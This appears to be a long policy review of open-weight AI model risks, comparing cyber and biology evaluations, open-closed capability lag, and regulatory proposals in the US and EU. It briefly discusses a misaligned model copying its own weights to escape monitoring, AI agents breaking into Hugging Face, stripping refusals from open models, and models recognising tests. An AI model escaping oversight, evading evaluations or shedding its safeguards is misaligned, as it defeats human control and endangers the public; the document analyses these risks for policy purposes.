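Even if all five premises are true, keeping one model closed achieves little if another company publishes an equally capable one. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks this has already happened with hacking. Uren reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit hacking abilities to well-meaning people.

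Brockman accepts much of this and treats closure as a delay. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. He writes that other companies have since published open models only a few months behind the frontier, and that another, due at the end of August, seemed likely to speed up the threat significantly. He doesn't name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* points out that his link leads to GLM-5.3.

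He doesn't ask anyone to ban it. Most of the essay is advice on how to use the time. Brockman had GPT-5.6 Sol check his simple personal website, where he expected to find little wrong. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, including one that would have let attackers forge emails from him, and fixed them over the next hour. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* makes the same appeal on behalf of hospitals, water treatment plants and other services that people depend on.

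AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Anthropic used its head start to give Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A few months is enough time for a large software company to fix many flaws, but probably not for a small hospital that hasn't updated its computers in years.

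### Three different harms

People who warn about open models often conflate three harms: misuse by criminals and terrorists, gains to hostile states, and misaligned AI that nobody can control. Open release affects the risk of each to a different degree.

Open release matters most for criminals and terrorists, because they usually can't train a capable model themselves and closed developers can turn them away. In one possible case, researchers at Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. That alone doesn't show whether the attackers needed an open model.

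Amodei calls misuse his secondary concern and says open models may carry more of this risk than closed ones. But he thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would be useless, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build better AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He calls it "irrelevant" to this danger whether anyone publishes a model's weights, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He would rather deny China advanced chips and stop its companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

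This is convincing for China, which can train its own models, but less so for governments that can't. According to the February 2026 post, China, Russia and other authoritarian states already use open models like DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. MIRI adds that publishing training data and code could help foreign militaries and oppressive regimes build more capable systems of their own. But the open models these governments use are mostly Chinese, so American companies wouldn't block access to them by keeping their own models closed.

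MIRI worries that a capable misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might copy its own weights to a computer where nobody is monitoring it. Large developers might eventually learn to prevent this in the models they run, but if a model's weights are public, thousands of other people can run it too, and many will take fewer precautions or none.

MIRI said in 2024 that the models of the time probably couldn't escape in this way. Today the most capable models are closed, and they are the most likely to get out of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the urgent danger comes from models that leading labs use internally to build better ones. Current open models aren't capable enough to improve themselves like this, and smaller labs don't have the computing power.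 The writer discloses working for a company that serves open models, but the point about computing power is reasonable.

Alexander adds that if the closed companies learn to align their models, they will have about six months to prepare before open models catch up. So open release would contribute to this harm mainly later, once careless people can get a model that is dangerous to run carelessly.

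### How narrow the claim usually is

Amodei writes that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open models. He agrees with much of the letter that Microsoft and the others signed, including on wider access, competition and customers' control. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and he is especially doubtful about this in biology. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the tests should settle whether open ones are riskier.

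The others are similarly restrained. Seger and colleagues object only to openly releasing some highly capable models, and think even those might become safe to release as society gets better at resisting attacks. AISI says open models bring real benefits, and its researchers use them for safety work. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, told *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

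Some critics doubt that the claim is so narrow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) argues that advocating "what amounts to a ban" is the same as advocating a ban. Alexander calls Amodei's statement ambiguous, noting that it doesn't address what should happen once open models have dangerous hacking abilities, which the industry expected within a year.

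The critics have a point, because a mandatory test must have consequences for a model that fails. The developer of a closed model might pass by adding better filters, but filters don't help once the weights are public. Developers of many dangerous open models that failed would therefore be unable to publish them. This would ban particular models, and more of them as models improve, unless defences or safeguards improved too. It would still not affect the small and specialised models that most people need, such as the one that checks cassava plants.

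### Those who go further

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has called for a ban on open-sourcing large models. Balakrishnan and McIntyre, in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, quote him as saying that open-sourcing them is "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", the electronics chain. The comparison conveys the worry that anyone could get hold of something terrible, but it fits current models poorly because they have thousands of ordinary uses, unlike nuclear weapons.

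MIRI would shift the burden of proof to developers, who could publish weights only if they can be confident that doing so won't cause significant harm. It writes that developers "should not be allowed to impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public". It also believes that nobody can yet reliably rule out dangerous abilities in a model. Together, these positions would stop the release of any model powerful enough to worry about, however well it did in tests. However, MIRI thought the models of 2024 should be more open, for the sake of safety research.

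Zvi titled one part of his newsletter "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He accepts that people can disagree about how capable a model must be before this matters, and says the threshold has turned out higher than he expected. But he rejects the idea that society can adapt by defending against a few known threats. He argues that once models pass some level of ability, a world full of open ones leads either to humans losing control or to governments controlling people much more tightly because they can no longer control the models. He thinks people would have stayed "a lot more free" if the developer had never released the weights.

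This reverses the argument about concentrated power, since open models would end up giving governments more power over everyone. The February 2026 post describes the same danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had told its author that far more powerful closed systems would probably find and stop any terrorists who used an open model. The author replies that this would require surveillance of nearly everyone in the world who runs such models, which no country could set up alone or in time. The author still doesn't support regulating open models today, and says that losing them would be tragic because they are one of the few checks on frontier AI companies.

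## The case for deciding model by model, and what governments have done

Amodei's proposal for a mandatory test with consequences belongs to a third position in the dispute, which is that models should be judged one by one rather than by whether they are open. Each new model should be tested for dangerous abilities, and the result should determine whether and how the developer may release it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) likewise argues that regulation should be based on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone.

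Many people on both sides can accept that much. The disagreements return once somebody has to write the rule down.

### How a capability rule works

The rule needs a list of dangers. Nearly every list includes help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Amodei adds misalignment. Others add large-scale manipulation, or AI research that runs without people and could speed up all the other dangers.

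Deciding model by model also requires a threshold, and people have proposed several kinds. The easiest to measure is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer knows before any testing. But computing is only a stand-in for ability, and it becomes a less reliable one as training methods improve. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as break into a well-defended network without human help. Other thresholds are set by the harm that could result. For example, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Harm thresholds come closest to what people care about, but no test measures potential harm directly, so somebody has to estimate it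 from what the model did in the laboratory.

Testing an open model means testing what other people could turn it into. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as useful as it could make it for biological and cyber misuse. This version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" risk level, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

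AI companies disagree about who should be able to stop a release. Under OpenAI's policy proposal, the evaluator can't stop one, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Models below the threshold usually face no extra duties or very light ones, so no one would inspect the cassava model.

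### Anthropic's version: test everything above a line

In his July statement, Amodei called for testing models before release and fully exempting less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. Anthropic (2026) had published the details in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

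Such a developer would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. It would publish a summary of the results. At least one independent evaluator, with no financial interest in the company, would then check its assessment and publish a review. A government agency would read all of this and could act in four situations:

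- The developer hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying more models until the problem was fixed or, in extreme cases, make the developer restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency, such as a law requiring it to go to court for each of these remedies or forbidding it to act on its own opinion of a model's danger.

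This scheme suits closed models much better than open ones. The agency acts mostly on models that are already out, which is too late if the developer has published the weights. The framework also judges models "as deployed", with their active safeguards, and has no rule for counting a refusal that a user can remove in minutes. The money thresholds that exempt small companies could also exempt a lab that trains a dangerous model cheaply and gives it away. Amodei's demand for testing before release would help with the timing, but the framework doesn't require anyone to wait for the agency's approval.

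### "Beyond the Binary": more dangerous models, narrower release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a range of outcomes instead of pass or fail. Most models would stay freely downloadable. A model that crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked, much as UK Biobank releases medical data. Other users could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models would stay unreleased.

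They start with an example from 2025, when Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1 was free to download, though it scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. They acknowledge that general ability isn't the same as skill with pathogens, so R1 wasn't necessarily more dangerous, but nobody had applied the same test to both models.

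They want government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute to write the tests and set the thresholds with help from specialists, but the specialists may disagree. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from RAND. Both found that AI couldn't yet make such a weapon without substantial human expertise. The Academies looked mainly at specialised tools, such as those for designing proteins, and sounded fairly calm, while RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. A regulator who read only the Academies' report would set a different threshold from one who read only RAND's.

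The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, since a model that can't be shown to be safe stays closed. It gives no numbers for any tier. Weights shared under the tier for vetted researchers can also leak. Meta released LLaMA this way, and the weights were on 4chan a week later. The sandbox avoids that problem because the weights never leave it.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai: a lower bar for open weights

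The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is the most detailed of the three on open models. Z.ai, which publishes open models and developed GLM-5.3, helped write it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety. The framework is voluntary, and the developer applies it to its own models.

The developer sorts each model into a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model in full, provided the model would be acceptably safe even with its refusals removed. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, and a red one stays unpublished pending re-evaluation. The developer chooses the zone by weighing four things together: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after the best modification a well-funded attacker could make, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year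 could therefore be acceptable in two years if hospitals and water companies had fixed their systems by then.

According to the framework, ordinary users could misuse a very large model even though they can't retrain it, because a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and upload the result for them to download. So a developer can't assume that a model is safe because modifying it is hard.

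The framework's most important rule is that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't filter requests or ban users. This is sensible, but it means that openness does affect the decision, since an open and a closed model with identical test scores could get different decisions. Supporters of the third position can still say that openness matters only for models near the danger threshold, so the rule doesn't affect most open models.

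How thoroughly a developer must evaluate a model also depends on how it compares with the best closed ones. A model well below them needs only a simplified evaluation, while one that surpasses them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit.

The framework gives no numbers for how much lower the bar should be. It presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice because selected security companies tested the model before Z.ai published the weights. But after two weeks of restricted access, Z.ai published the model in full, and Anthropic's researchers then defeated its safeguards most of the time. An outsider can't tell from the framework whether Z.ai thought the model was green by then, or what result would have made it red.

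| | Anthropic | Özcan and colleagues | *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Above a computing threshold, from large developers | Advanced general-purpose open models | Open models near the frontier |
| Who sets the limit | Law and a government agency | AI safety institutes | The developer, using shared red lines |
| What happens above it | Fines, blocked deployments, restricted use | Checked researchers, sandbox or no release | Staged release or suspension |
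| Does openness lower the limit? | Not stated | The developer must show that openness is safe | Yes |

### What a test can miss

MIRI's objection, that new techniques bring out abilities testers couldn't find before release, applies to all three schemes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* answers that developers should attack their own model before anyone else does, by fine-tuning it, editing its weights and merging it with other models. These attacks give a better idea of the most a model can do than ordinary tests, which show only the least it can do.

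They still cover only known attacks. The framework also acknowledges that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that methods for testing a safeguard's durability can overstate it. It calls for developers to test again whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes. Retesting is a real remedy for a closed model, but a bad result for an open one can only inform the decision about the next model.

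A regulator can allow for this by keeping a margin, so that a model fails if it comes close to the danger threshold. A cautious regulator would choose a wide margin and block many models that would have done no harm, while a supporter of openness would want a narrow one. Testing doesn't settle how wide the margin should be, but it reduces the disagreement, because a model far below the threshold is clearly safe whatever the margin.

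Comparing each new model with the last one creates another problem. If an open model is only slightly more dangerous than those already out, its developer can fairly say that publishing it adds little risk. The next developer can say the same about the next model. After ten releases the total increase may be large, although no single release looked reckless. Developers who follow the framework are supposed to review the trend from time to time for this reason, but a single developer can't do much about a trend that its competitors are also driving.

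### Developers abroad and small developers

A national law might bind only developers who were already careful. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, so an American test they ignored would mainly stop Americans from publishing competitors. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and Anthropic wrote in the July statement that "even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China has as much to fear from them as anyone.

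Some signs suggest that he could be right. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 even though no American law required it to. China's cybersecurity standards committee has called for open-source developers to specify forbidden uses and warn people about risks. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering export controls on its own open models. Uren doubts that the Chinese government will remain comfortable for long with its companies releasing powerful models to everyone when the safeguards are easy to remove. None of these steps is an agreement to let anyone inspect a model, and Beijing might restrict exports only to keep a technical advantage.

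A country can also regulate the sites that distribute models. Hugging Face and GitHub are American, so a US law could require them to refuse any model that had failed a test or had not been tested, though that would stop only casual misusers.

Supporters of openness worry more about who can afford to comply. Mishcon de Reya warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies while failing to stop sophisticated attackers. In *ai safety* on the blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) mocked Amodei's opposition to a ban with the headline "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good".

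Anthropic's thresholds reasonably address the concern about small companies, and a developer that spends a billion dollars a year on research can pay for an evaluator. The harder case is a mid-sized company that wants to publish a model near the frontier and has less money than OpenAI but enough to meet the thresholds. Anthropic suggests that companies pay into a common fund for evaluators, which would help if contributions were based on revenue. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random.

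People who want tighter control worry instead that nobody is ready to run the tests. Discussing OpenAI's proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that most of what such a regime would need doesn't exist yet, including defined thresholds and institutions to assess models. Anthropic says much the same about independent evaluators. A law that took effect before evaluators were ready would either delay every release or let models through without proper testing.

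Even a supporter of testing may write a weak law. Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaked in October 2026, and Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Anthropic agreed to revise the bill within four days of the leak, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

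### First decisions in Washington and Brussels

The NTIA's July 2024 report was the US government's first full answer, and it was a version of the third position that set no threshold. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them in the future. It advised the government to collect evidence about what the models could do, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to restrict particular models if those signs appeared. The order that had commissioned the study was revoked six months later. A year after the report, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American rules specifically for open-weight models.

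The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, mainly the technical documents that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and publish its weights and information about its design and use. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that require some users to sign a separate commercial agreement, so Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify.

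The exemption does not apply at all to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not the weights are public. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

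Özcan and colleagues feared that regulators might still regulate open models less strictly in practice. Protecting weights from theft makes no sense once anyone can download them, and tracking incidents is hard when nobody sees how people use the model. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, therefore relies on measures a developer can take before release.

The law can also make someone who modifies a model responsible for it, but only if the change is large. The Commission's rule of thumb sets the threshold at a third of the computing used in the original training, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

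### The July 2026 argument over Chinese models

Two years after the NTIA's advice, parts of the Trump administration considered going much further. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, reports appeared around 20 July that officials were weighing restrictions on Chinese models. Some reports described a ban on American companies using them.

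Officials talked mainly about theft. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies can't export certain goods without a licence. Listing Moonshot could cut it off from chips, but wouldn't by itself stop an American from running a copy of K3.

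Uren thought the internal debate was already over and that some listings were almost certain. He opposed a general ban because Chinese open models were cheap, ran on a company's own machines and had proved useful for security work that American models refused to do. The accusation of theft was also weaker than officials suggested. Although OpenAI had good reason to complain, Dean Ball, who works on strategy there, didn't think distillation could explain K3's performance.

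A ban on American use would have addressed neither side's concerns well. As Amodei argued, it wouldn't have stopped attackers. It would also have treated harmless and dangerous Chinese models the same way.

Despite the threat, Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as planned, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a month later. Americans could download both from Hugging Face. The golden age of open models, which Uren had suspected was ending, continued at least through the summer.

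### Open weights in the federal bills

Congress has moved toward testing instead. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights clearly meets this definition, so an open release would carry the same duties as a closed one. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), those duties would grow with the size of the developer, which partly answers the worry about small companies.

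Other bills would restrict open release more tightly. A 2025 bill to create a testing programme under the Department of Energy explicitly mentions open-source release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would forbid developers to deploy a covered model in any form unless they took part in the programme and handed over weights, code and training data on request.

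The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Developers can't do that to copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Even without mentioning openness, the bill would therefore ban open release of every model it covered, however well the model did in tests, unless its sponsors made an exception.

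In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills as of 4 December, none of which had passed. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, with power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

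The proposals differ over who tests and how much a developer must prove. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model was released, which would give a legal basis to the way the administration already treats leading closed models. For an open model, that approval would be the government's only real chance to block it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to do the checking. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, and would make developers liable for harm their models autonomously cause to others.

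The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, those released just before these measures took effect would match closed models released about a year after the act became law. An emergency order could block the release of one of these open models, but only if someone recognised the danger in time.

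## How much an open model adds to what attackers can already do

Whoever gets the power to block an open model will have to judge how much harm its release would add. A model that can plan a cyberattack might add almost none if attackers already have tools that plan attacks equally well.

### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 colleagues proposed a way to work this out in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. One of their examples is automated vulnerability detection, meaning software that searches other software for security flaws:

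1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to teams working for governments.
2. Work out the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had programs that bombard software with odd inputs until it crashes, and free toolkits for breaking in. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
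3. List the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, pay outsiders to report flaws, and run the same search tools themselves.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the team knew of no attacker who had successfully used one to automate the search.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any added risk. Models could also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems.
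6. State the assumptions. The team assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them, and that better models wouldn't drastically change the balance.

They concluded that open models added little risk of this kind. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce and which are hard to stop. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six studies weren't necessarily wrong, but none could show by itself that open models increased the danger.

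The 2024 answer on hacking is out of date. Step four relied on a lack of evidence, but Fasano and colleagues now judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. The method is still useful, though Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

How much an open model adds depends on who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave the attacker vague, and suggests describing attackers by six attributes, including skill, money and time. A model that explains a standard laboratory procedure could help a novice a lot but be no help to a state weapons programme. A model that saves experts weeks of work might greatly help the state programme but not the novice.

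### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI asked similar questions before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

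In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to help with biological misuse and another to help with hacking, and released neither. They compared these versions with o3 and three open models (DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking). In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

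The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It generally beat the other open models, but often only slightly. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests and found the model about level with o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of R1. The model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

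The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. It scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. That many attempts would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

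OpenAI's safety advisers agreed that even the worst versions stayed below the High capability threshold. Other open models already came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI judged the added risk small and released gpt-oss. Only gpt-oss got the extra training, which made it look more dangerous relative to its rivals and so made the comparison more cautious. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data and better tools might have made their versions more capable.

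The study was a serious attempt to measure the worst case, but its results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The hacking version failed mainly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early, and newer models are much better at long tasks. In the summer of 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The simulated network has no active defenders, so this result mainly suggests a danger to small organisations with weak security.

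### Choosing the baseline

An open model's marginal risk depends on what people compare it with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening on openness in AI, summarises advice to compare open models with either closed models or older technologies. People can also compare a new open model with existing ones. The marginal risk of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is very different under each of these comparisons.

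GLM-5.2 adds a lot to what attackers can do with the web alone. They can use a search engine to find out how an attack works, but it can't carry out the attack, while GLM-5.2 completes about a third of The Last Ones by itself.

GLM-5.2 adds much less to what attackers could already do with the open models available for download. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it solved 39 percent of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with an estimated 32 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

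How much an open model adds to what attackers can get from closed models depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 therefore gave attackers almost nothing new if they could already get around Opus 4.6's safeguards, but nearly all of that ability if those safeguards reliably stopped them. GLM-5.2's own safeguards wouldn't have stopped them, because although it refused most openly malicious requests, it never refused to develop an attack when the task didn't sound malicious.

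The choice of comparison also affected OpenAI's study. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a copy of o3 that didn't refuse requests, which made the open model look less risky than it would have beside the o3 that customers could use. That comparison is reasonable if attackers can easily get around the public model's refusals, but the study didn't test whether they could.

For a single release, the fairest baseline seems to be whatever attackers could use the day before, including other open models, and closed ones to the extent that their safeguards fail. But every release raises this baseline, so small increases can add up unnoticed. On CAISI's scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. An open model that scores 40 points higher than the last one improves the odds by only about a quarter, but after ten such models the odds would be ten times as high as at the start.

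Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk. Comparing every new model with the same older one would also help. Moonshot's K3, published only six weeks after GLM-5.2, got six steps further through The Last Ones on average. Either model looks like a much bigger change when compared with gpt-oss, which couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks a year earlier.

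### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding which closed model an open one matches and comparing their release dates. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of hacking, and the hardest required about ten years of experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated network called The Last Ones. It trusts the results from the short tasks more because it has only a few simulated networks.

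CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and combined the results of many tests into scores for hacking and general ability. Epoch AI similarly combines test results in its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index for hacking.

Mozilla used data on the longest tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long the tasks take a person. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so open models' lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

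*How far behind are open models* uses 17 tests, nine with public questions and eight that are at least partly private. Whenever a closed model first passes a certain score, the analysis measures how long it takes an open model to pass the same score.

| | What it measures | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
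| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Several | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | Several | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | Several | 8 to 10 months |

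The difference between public and private test results suggests that some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on questions like those in the public tests. This would fit CAISI's results for GLM-5.2. Z.ai described the model's coding as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software test. Some testers may also have used hosts that ran the open models badly, which would exaggerate the lag.

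It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a longer lag in 2025, and Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed ones. But the estimate of the general lag in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and *How far behind are open models* found that the gap had grown since DeepSeek released R1. AISI's range also understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking.

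These figures are of limited use to a developer deciding how long to wait, because they show the age of the closed models that today's open models can match, not how soon open models will match today's best closed one. That could take longer after an unusually large advance, such as Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On a test of developing attacks from known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. When UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 the same test, it did not gain the ability to run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

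### What newer models can do in biology

The studies by RAND and OpenAI that found no significant advantage over the internet tested much weaker models. In April 2026, SecureBio gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a 322-question test of practical virology, mostly about troubleshooting experiments. The model scored 52 percent, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done the same.

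This weakens the argument that models only repeat what anyone can find online, because the test includes practical knowledge that scientists usually pick up in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Anyone could remove most such safeguards from an open model with the same abilities.

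There is less evidence about open models themselves. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 got 91 percent on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, about the same as Opus 4.8. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether the sensitive answers were correct, so the result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than the American models, but not how much a terrorist could learn from it.

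A model with expert knowledge might not enable a novice to make a weapon, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. Experts could benefit sooner. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents let experts test and improve far more biological designs than before, which could also speed up dangerous work. SecureBio's testers thought GPT-5.5's refusals would probably reduce its help to novices more than its help to experienced researchers.

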